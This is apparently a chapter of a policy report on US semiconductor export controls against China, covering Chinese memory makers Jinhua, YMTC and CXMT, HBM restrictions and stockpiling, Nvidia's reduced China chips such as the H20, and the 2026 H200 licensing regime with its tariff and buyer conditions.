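Memory factories depend on many of the same foreign machines as SMIC. In 2016 Chinese local governments and state funds backed three new companies to reduce the country's reliance on foreign memory: Fujian Jinhua, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Jinhua and CXMT chose DRAM, the fast working memory in computers, which manufacturers also use to build HBM. YMTC makes NAND flash, the slower memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives. BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List before its factory was ready and YMTC about three years after it started production. BIS has not listed CXMT.

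### Jinhua's unfinished factory

Jinhua was building a plant worth more than $5 billion and getting its technology from UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Micron, the only large American DRAM maker, sued both companies in December 2017, accusing them of stealing its trade secrets. BIS added Jinhua to the Entity List on 30 October 2018, and the Justice Department announced criminal charges two days later.

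The official reason for the listing was unusual because the harm the Department of Commerce described was competition from a company that had not yet sold chips in volume. According to the department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), Jinhua was close to completing substantial DRAM capacity, and the extra output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. The department tied this to national security because the US military uses those suppliers' memory.

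Jinhua could keep the machines it already had, but it couldn't finish setting them up. A DRAM wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a change in one often means adjusting others. The toolmakers' engineers install and calibrate the machines, then help the factory run test wafers for months until enough chips work. Their advice can count as controlled technology under the EAR, so after the listing they needed a licence to give it. Engineers from the American toolmakers left within days, and UMC suspended its work developing the chip for Jinhua. By early 2019, Jinhua's plan for volume production had collapsed.

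In Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, chip analyst Linley Gwennap named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as Jinhua's likely suppliers. They had much less to lose than Jinhua. KLA's chief executive told investors he expected no financial impact in 2018 or 2019.

On 27 February 2024 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage and the other charges after a non-jury trial. She found that prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC had pleaded guilty to a trade secret offence in 2020 and paid $60 million. The acquittal did not reverse the listing, and it came more than five years too late to save the original project. Jinhua did eventually produce memory chips. Tom's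 Hardware's *China's CXMT begins producing DDR5 memory* mentions reports from November 2024 that Jinhua and CXMT were selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM, at half the usual price.

### YMTC's working factory

YMTC lost American support too, but by then it knew how to make its product. It had produced flash memory since 2019, and in 2022 it was among the first companies to sell a chip with more than 200 layers of memory cells. The October 2022 rules required a licence to supply American equipment and services to factories making flash with 128 or more layers. That month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from YMTC's plant. In December, BIS added YMTC to the Entity List, citing the risk that it would pass American goods on to listed firms such as Huawei.

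The market research firm TrendForce warned at the time that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced flash by 2024, but YMTC instead released a better chip. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* reports finding the chip in a drive on sale to consumers and judges that YMTC was becoming competitive with Samsung and Micron.

YMTC is also expanding. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post from May, puts the capacity of its two existing factories at about 200,000 wafers a month and says that three more are coming, each with a capacity of 100,000. About half of the first new plant's capacity is reportedly for DRAM, and YMTC is reportedly working on HBM. Borecraft is a weak source for exact figures, but if the reported plan is accurate, YMTC, which BIS listed as a flash maker, may become a second Chinese source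 of memory for AI chips.

### CXMT's legal position

CXMT started producing DRAM in 2019 and kept access to many American machines. The October 2022 rules restricted supplies to factories making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. CXMT later ran an 18.5-nanometre process, according to AleksandarK's *CXMT Starts 18.5 nm DRAM Production*, which cites the trade newspaper DigiTimes. In December 2024 and January 2025, BIS replaced the 18-nanometre test with limits based on memory cell size and density, which are harder to avoid by relabelling a process.

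BIS had still not put CXMT on the Entity List as of 12 November 2026, Shepardson reported in *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (2026). According to a June Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2026), a government committee had approved new listings that the administration then did not publish. CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others were left off the list because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added companies every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made no additions after October 2025. On 12 November Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology.

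The Pentagon has taken a harder line on CXMT. It put the company on the Section 1260H list in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). CXMT sued in Washington on 28 August. A lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects the case to test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. A victory would restore CXMT's access to Pentagon contracts and help its reputation, but would not change what it may buy under the EAR.

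### Before production and after it

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | DRAM | NAND flash | DRAM |
| Start of volume production | Not before its listing | 2019 | 2019 |
| Entity List | October 2018 | December 2022 | Not listed as of 12 November 2026 |
| Later position | Selling older DRAM in late 2024 | About 200,000 wafers a month in May 2026 | 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |

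Jinhua and CXMT are the closest comparison because they were the same age, both chose to make DRAM, and both were preparing for production in 2018. CXMT was able to finish its first factory with foreign help and became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. YMTC lost foreign help, but it already had working processes, trained staff and income from sales, so it could keep its lines running while it looked for Chinese machines and spare parts.

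Timing probably explains much of the difference, but Jinhua also relied on UMC for its chip technology, while YMTC had developed its own design and had investors who could put in billions of dollars more. BIS also listed Jinhua when China had few toolmakers. The comparison still suggests that a control does the most damage while a company is learning to produce, because the foreign supplier then provides knowledge as well as goods. The United States acted at that stage on HBM, which no Chinese company was making in large quantities in 2024.

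### Why AI chips need fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. To produce each token, the chip multiplies numbers by the model's parameters, the values it learned in training. A large model has far too many parameters to fit in the small memory on the processor itself, so the chip reads them from HBM again for every token. This sets a ceiling on the speed of an answer:

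tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

To generate each token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters has to read 70 gigabytes from memory. Nvidia's H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 69 tokens per second for one user. Its computing power would allow about 14,000, since each token takes two operations per parameter and the chip does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's computing power, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can still generate about 57 tokens per second.

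Operators reduce the waiting by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters can serve all of them. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token. But the chip has to store and reread a separate record of each user's conversation, which takes more memory and bandwidth as the conversation gets longer. Training processes many tokens together and depends more on arithmetic.

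### What is in a stack

HBM gets its speed from the number of its connections. A manufacturer grinds DRAM chips until they are thinner than a sheet of paper, makes thousands of tiny vertical holes in each and fills them with metal. It then stacks and bonds eight or twelve of them on a base chip that manages the flow of data. An HBM3E stack, the type in the H200, has 1,024 data lines to the processor, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. At 9.6 billion bits per second on each line, the stack transfers about 1.2 terabytes per second. Notebookcheck gives the same figure, and capacities of 24 gigabytes for eight layers and 36 for twelve.

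Each layer also adds a risk of ruining the whole stack. If 96% of layers were added without a fault, about 72% of eight-layer stacks would work, but at 84% only about a quarter would. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* therefore predicts that stacking and bonding will limit Chinese supply even if CXMT makes good DRAM chips.

SK Hynix earned 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and other suppliers had no measurable share.

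### The December 2024 controls and the stockpile

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) made HBM a controlled product in its own right. Until then, Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List could generally buy it freely. BIS set the limit at a memory bandwidth density (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack, which covers roughly 120 square millimetres, has a density of about 10, five times the limit. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the control covered every HBM stack then in production. The control also applied to stacks made in South Korea, through the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

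The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some sales of older memory. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, roughly the level of the HBM2 generation of 2016. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country and no Chinese parent company. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for that processor.

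Chinese buyers expected the rule because American officials' plans had leaked by the summer of 2024. Reuters reported that August that Huawei, Baidu and smaller companies were stockpiling HBM from Samsung. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The rule then gave sellers until 31 December to comply. Samsung had needed a licence to supply Huawei since August 2020, but not to supply most other Chinese companies, and many of the HBM stacks may have reached Huawei through them.

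SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks before the ban. At eight per chip, that would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei's Ascends of 2024 and 2025 would have used about 8 million stacks, based on the same firm's shipment estimates and counting four for each single-die 910B. The remaining 5 million would supply about 640,000 more 910Cs. That figure is probably too high, because it leaves out waste and any stacks that went into earlier chips or to other companies. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 was 510,000 Ascends with foreign HBM, including smuggled stacks.

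The stockpile thus delayed the effect of the controls by at least a year. By October 2026 the shortage was severe. Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%.

### CXMT's attempt to make HBM

CXMT has made progress, but more slowly than many headlines suggested. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a DigiTimes report that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, but cautioned that it might be inaccurate. American toolmakers had licences to supply CXMT with equipment at the time. In October 2025 DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that Huawei had received samples of HBM3, two generations newer,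 and that large-scale production would follow in 2026. CXMT then delayed production to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

In August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Reuters added details on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the plans. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each usable one. By then Samsung was selling HBM4, the next generation. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said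 mass production was possible in 2027.

CXMT could make HBM3 in large volumes despite poor yields if it used enough wafers. Borecraft reported in May that CXMT was moving about 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its output, to HBM3, and aimed to start mass production at the end of 2026. With roughly 500 memory chips per wafer and a yield of 25%, this would give more than 900,000 eight-layer stacks a month, enough for over 110,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. The shortage in October came before mass production was due to start, so it does not show whether CXMT can reach that volume.

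### The memory market in 2026

HBM also competes with standard DRAM for factory space. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers for the same number of gigabytes. As the three leading makers moved capacity to HBM, other buyers ran short of DRAM. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) described surging DRAM prices in August.

CXMT benefits from those prices in phone memory, where it is strongest. Its newest phone memory matches the data speed of mainstream flagship products from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, but the company still trails them in server memory, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). CXMT planned the IPO, on Shanghai's technology exchange, to fund further growth. Estimates of its current production vary widely. Borecraft gave 290,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, while Notebookcheck later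 put its two main factories at about 200,000, rising to 350,000 by the end of 2026.

High DRAM prices also make HBM expensive for CXMT to produce, because each wafer it uses for stacks that mostly fail could have become ordinary DRAM sold at a good profit. Chinese AI chip designers need HBM badly enough to pay far above the world price, which may make up for that lost profit. If it doesn't, CXMT's HBM output will depend on how much money Beijing is willing to have the company or the state lose on it.

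## Nvidia's reduced chips for China, 2022 to 2025

The controls on machines and memory limit what Chinese factories can make. Since 2022 the United States has also limited which finished AI chips Chinese companies can buy, especially Nvidia's. Nvidia twice responded by designing chips just below the limits, and it sold the last of them, the H20, without a licence until April 2025.

### From named firms to a whole country

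The Entity List works when BIS can identify the buyer it is worried about. In 2015 BIS listed four Chinese organisations whose supercomputers it believed were used in nuclear weapons work, and added more computing organisations in 2019 and 2021. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were not on the list and could buy any chip Nvidia made. A listed laboratory could try to get the same chips from a dealer, or rent time on them from an unlisted company.

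In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the new H100. On 7 October BIS extended the requirement to any manufacturer's chips above certain limits, whoever the buyer in China was, and it reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

When a rule restricts chips by their technical specifications, BIS no longer has to find out who is behind an order. But a chipmaker can redesign its chip to fall outside the rule more easily than a listed company can change its identity.

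### The limits of 2022 and the A800 and H800

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip's speed multiplied by the bit length, the forerunner of TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, excluding memory. The A100 narrowly met both, with a score of 4,992 and 600 gigabytes per second on Nvidia's own chip-to-chip links alone.

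BIS included connection speed because no single chip can train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips that must repeatedly exchange results, so slow connections keep the processors waiting.

Nvidia lowered only the connection speed. The A800, a version of the A100 for China, came out within weeks of the rule, and the H800, based on the H100, followed in March 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia has three more AI chips for China, circumventing US bans again*. Both chips exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's links. The H800's ordinary connection to the rest of the server added at most 128, for a maximum total of 528, below the rule's limit of 600. Nvidia had to make the reduction permanent because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the limit.

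According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*, Nvidia also reduced the two chips' processing performance. Nvidia slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, but the chip was as fast as the H100 at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used for AI.

The slower connections hindered Chinese developers fairly little. If the chips in a server spend a tenth of a training run exchanging data at the H100's 900 gigabytes per second, the exchanges take 2.25 times as long at the H800's 400, and the whole run takes about 12% longer. Good programmers can avoid part of this delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data. The limit also did not apply to the separate network between servers. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

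Chinese companies bought these chips in large numbers. TechHQ's *Nvidia unveils H200, and three more chips tailored for China* reports that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent spent $1 billion on about 100,000 A800s in August 2023. That is $10,000 each, half the price it reports for an Nvidia AI chip on China's underground market that June. SemiAnalysis estimated total shipments of the A800 and H800 in the hundreds of thousands, according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules*.

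### The limits of 2023

On 17 October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed to identify controlled chips. As CSET points out, this was the very measure around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence because of their processing power alone. BIS kept the limit of 4,800, now expressed as TPP, and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the processor die in square millimetres

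Without a limit on density, a manufacturer could have sold the same computing power in smaller chips. Cutting an H100 into eight equal parts would give chips with a TPP of about 1,980 each, far below 4,800. But each would have the same density as the whole chip, 19.4. The bureau described the density limit in its announcement as a way to pre-empt future workarounds.

The new rule for data centre chips had four tests. For the two lower tests, a seller could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia designed the H20 so that none of the four applied.

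| Test in the 2023 rule | Requirement for China | H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | Licence | TPP too low |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Licence | Density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification | Density too low |

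The H20 missed the third test by little more than 1%. Nvidia kept the chip's density low by using the full-sized H100 die, about 814 square millimetres, and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. An H20 therefore takes up as much of a TSMC wafer as an H100 does.

SemiAnalysis revealed the H20 in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* in November 2023, before the new rule took effect. Nvidia already had samples, along with two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. A few weeks later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence for another 16 months.

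Gupta (2024) calls this sequence "whack-a-mole" and regards limits based on performance thresholds as deeply flawed. The criticism fits the 2022 rule better than the 2023 one. The H800, designed to meet the 2022 rule, kept almost everything that mattered for AI, while the H20, designed to meet the 2023 rule, had 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100. The 2023 rule closed the gap BIS knew about but still did not limit memory.

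### What the H20 could do

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,830 | 15,830 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Chip-to-chip links, gigabytes per second | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Needed a licence for China from | 2022 | October 2023 | April 2025 |

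The H20 had the full connection speed that the H800 lacked, because BIS no longer counted connection speed toward its export limits. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the speed as 900 gigabytes per second.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 trillion trillion operations. If the chips reach 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s finish in 18 days and 10,000 H20s in about 123. A company can make up the difference by using nearly seven times as many chips, but it also has to house, power and connect them. Gupta notes that Tencent reported training a large language model on H20s.

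Running a finished model for a single user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is 19% higher on the H20 than on the H100. SemiAnalysis reported a similar advantage of "over 20%" in 2023. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also gives 20%, and adds that the delay between tokens is 25% shorter, but only when the chip serves few users at once.

The H20's advantage shrinks as more users share a chip. With one-byte parameters, an H20 can serve about 37 users in the time it takes to read the model once from memory, and an H100 can serve about 295. Beyond those numbers, arithmetic speed becomes the limit. This is why Tom's Hardware could describe the H20 as 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work while others called it faster. Long conversations favour the H20 again because they need more memory bandwidth.

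### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS was bringing back the limit on connection speed that it had dropped 18 months earlier, and limiting memory bandwidth for the first time. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed a licence, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

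The official reason for the decision was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Since 2022 BIS had required licences for supplying many chips, including weaker ones like the H20, if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer in China. Shortly before the decision, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in *The H20 Problem* that this rule already made large H20 orders illegal. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. To stay below the supercomputer threshold, they would have had to spread the chips over some 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the chips were meant for supercomputers, though IFP could not show where they would go.

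Nvidia first expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion, after finding other uses for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its revenue.

### The reversal and the 15% share

In mid-July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology.

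The US government issued the licences in August on the unusual condition that Nvidia and AMD give it 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump confirmed the arrangement on 11 August and said he had first asked Huang for 20%.

The government's 15% share of revenue faces two main legal objections. First, the US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the president has no independent power to tax. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the port provided. The 15% share also depends on value. Second, the Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for submitting or processing licence applications. The administration could argue that the companies agreed voluntarily, but they had little choice because they could not export the chips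 without a licence.

No court has tested the arrangement. Nvidia and AMD would have been the obvious plaintiffs, but they preferred selling chips to suing. The White House said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Nvidia (2026) says in its quarterly report for February to April that officials expected "15% or more" but never published a regulation requiring it. For the H200, the administration later chose an import tariff instead.

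Members of Congress from both parties also objected in principle to tying H20 export licences to a payment. They argued that a payment would not reduce any threat the chip posed to national security, and that if it posed no threat, there was no reason to require a licence.

The arrangement raised little money. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026) reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licences, so the government's share would have been $9 million. At about $12,300 per chip, the average price in the earlier order, that revenue equals fewer than 5,000 chips.

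### Beijing turns the chip away

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited US proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Such proposals did exist, and IFP had recommended in *The H20 Problem* that BIS reward chipmakers for adding location checks, to make smuggling harder. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of access.

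In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work, and asked some to explain why they did not use domestic chips. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior officials. By the end of the month Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on the chip.

On 15 September China's competition regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them "degraded" products. When the regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020, it had required Nvidia to treat Chinese customers fairly. Nvidia now faced penalties in China for selling products it had degraded to comply with US law.

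IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) said that by December, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another reduced chip. Most reports described unpublished instructions to companies, so "banned" may be too strong.

Washington and Beijing both delayed sales at first. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, when licences were only beginning to arrive. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described Nvidia's data centre chip sales to China as essentially nil. By then Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell the H20, and Beijing's pressure on buyers had become the larger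 obstacle.

### Should the United States sell reduced chips?

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps developers there on American technology, particularly Nvidia's CUDA software. Developers who switch to Huawei help it improve its own software, which it can then offer to other countries along with its chips. In its report for early 2026, Nvidia says its exclusion has already helped competitors gain more developers and customers. After the 2022 rule, a constituent quoted by a member of Congress had similarly warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap.

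Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's as long as both governments let them choose. The best evidence comes from 2023, when they spent billions on Nvidia's A800 and H800 although they could have bought Huawei's Ascend chips. Even the H20, a noticeably worse Nvidia chip, attracted orders for more than a million units.

The claim that American research needs money from China is weaker. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) shows revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong.

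| Year to late January | From Chinese customers, $ billion | Total revenue, $ billion | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

The Chinese figures include gaming chips and chips that Chinese companies bought for use or resale elsewhere, so they overstate how much business the data centre controls put at risk. Nvidia could do without that business while demand elsewhere was growing so fast. From February to April 2026 it was effectively shut out of China's data centre market, yet it spent $6.3 billion on research and development, 58% more than a year earlier. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no data centre computing sales in China. The Chinese market, which Huang estimated at $50 billion, could matter more to Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

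Opponents of the sales argue that the chips give China computing power it cannot produce itself. IFP estimated in April 2025 that China had about a million H20s and that the pending order would more than double that number. Chinese demand for AI chips exceeded what Chinese factories could supply, so the order would not lead Huawei to buy fewer wafers from SMIC. On this view, each H20 adds to China's total instead of replacing one of Huawei's Ascend chips. IFP also argued that TSMC's capacity limited Nvidia's production, so making chips for China left fewer for American buyers.

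The 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H100s by TPP, but 1.55 million by memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis counted 653,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs shipped in 2025. The H20 order would have provided only about 38% as much processing performance as those chips, but roughly two and a half times as much memory bandwidth.

The dispute over the H20 is therefore partly about whether running models matters as much as training them. Training seemed more important when BIS set the limits in 2023, but IFP points out that this has changed. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improve their answers by generating long chains of text, and developers now have models produce training data and practise solving problems. These tasks all involve running models, which is what the H20 does best. IFP's argument is stronger on this point, and it undermines the claim that the H20 was harmless because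 it was slow at training.

The H800s that DeepSeek bought kept it on Nvidia's software and also gave it the computing power to train V3, so both sides are describing real effects. They disagree about which effect will matter more in ten years. The extra computing power is immediate and fairly easy to estimate. The benefit of keeping Chinese developers on American technology is uncertain, and since the summer of 2025 it has depended on Beijing, which has shown that it will turn away chips Chinese companies want.

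Nvidia had meanwhile planned another reduced chip, the B30A, with about half the computing power of its best Blackwell chip. Reducing a chip's power does little to limit a buyer who can order more chips. The Institute for Progress calculated that a Chinese company could use B30As to match an American training cluster for about 20% more. Trump decided against selling the B30A in November 2025, but the next month he approved sales of the H200, which Nvidia had not reduced for China.

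## The H200 licences of 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip, and was the same version that American customers bought. By May 2026 BIS had licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 H200s and equivalent AMD chips. The Chinese government let few of them in, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

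### What an exporter has to promise

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the decision into its regulations in January 2026. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), quotes BIS head Jeffrey Kessler as saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

BIS seems to have set the 21,000 TPP ceiling for case-by-case review to fit AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, still faces a presumption of denial.

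The volume cap is set separately for each chip model, at half of what US customers have received. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures it in total TPP and counts US deliveries from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, so it started with a large allowance. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero, so the rule ended the incentive to design reduced-performance chips for China.

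An exporter must also certify that the sale will not take foundry capacity away from American users of similar or better chips. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so on a strict reading almost any new production of H200s for China would fail this test. BIS says only that it will routinely check these self-certifications.

The independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections before each shipment, but it can do so by testing only a sample from each batch.

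The remaining conditions concern the buyer. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers, and list any remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and American officials normally need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a data centre and verify the information.

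Under one licence condition, a cloud company that buys the chips may not share the weights (trained parameters) of models trained on them with users the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba is a cloud company that also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

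The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026) relays a Reuters report that two of the intended buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, suggested edits to the proposed conditions through Nvidia in early 2026, before BIS granted the licences. A congressional committee had uncovered the exchange. The conditions were supposed to protect the United States from misuse by these same companies, though an exporter has good reason to ask customers whether they can meet a condition.

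### A tariff instead of a fee

The administration used an import tariff for the H200 instead of the legally doubtful 15% revenue share it had used for the H20. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. He exempted chips for American data centres.

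TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese customer would not normally pass through the United States. The BIS rule forces it to, because case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States and the laboratory must test the chips there. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that chips made abroad must therefore enter the country and incur the 25% duty before Nvidia can export them.

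This arrangement is easier to defend than the 15% share because Congress has given the president power over import duties. But the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it, and they leave again after testing, so a court could decide that the duty is really an unconstitutional tax on exports.

If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia later reported would have produced about $600 million in duty, compared with about $9 million from the H20.

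### Who received licences

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used that provision to publish records on the H200 and the MI325X. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes one of them, a BIS summary dated 11 May. By then companies had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868, or about 26%.

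The committee highlighted four buyers on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the same quantities for them.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | On the Section 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 2026 list |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 2026 list |
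| BYD | 4,000 | 2026 list |
| All other buyers | About 608,000 | |

Tencent and Alibaba both wanted far more. On 19 December 2025, Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, about three times the number BIS had approved for Tencent by May. Bloomberg reported in January that Alibaba had told Nvidia it was interested in more than 200,000.

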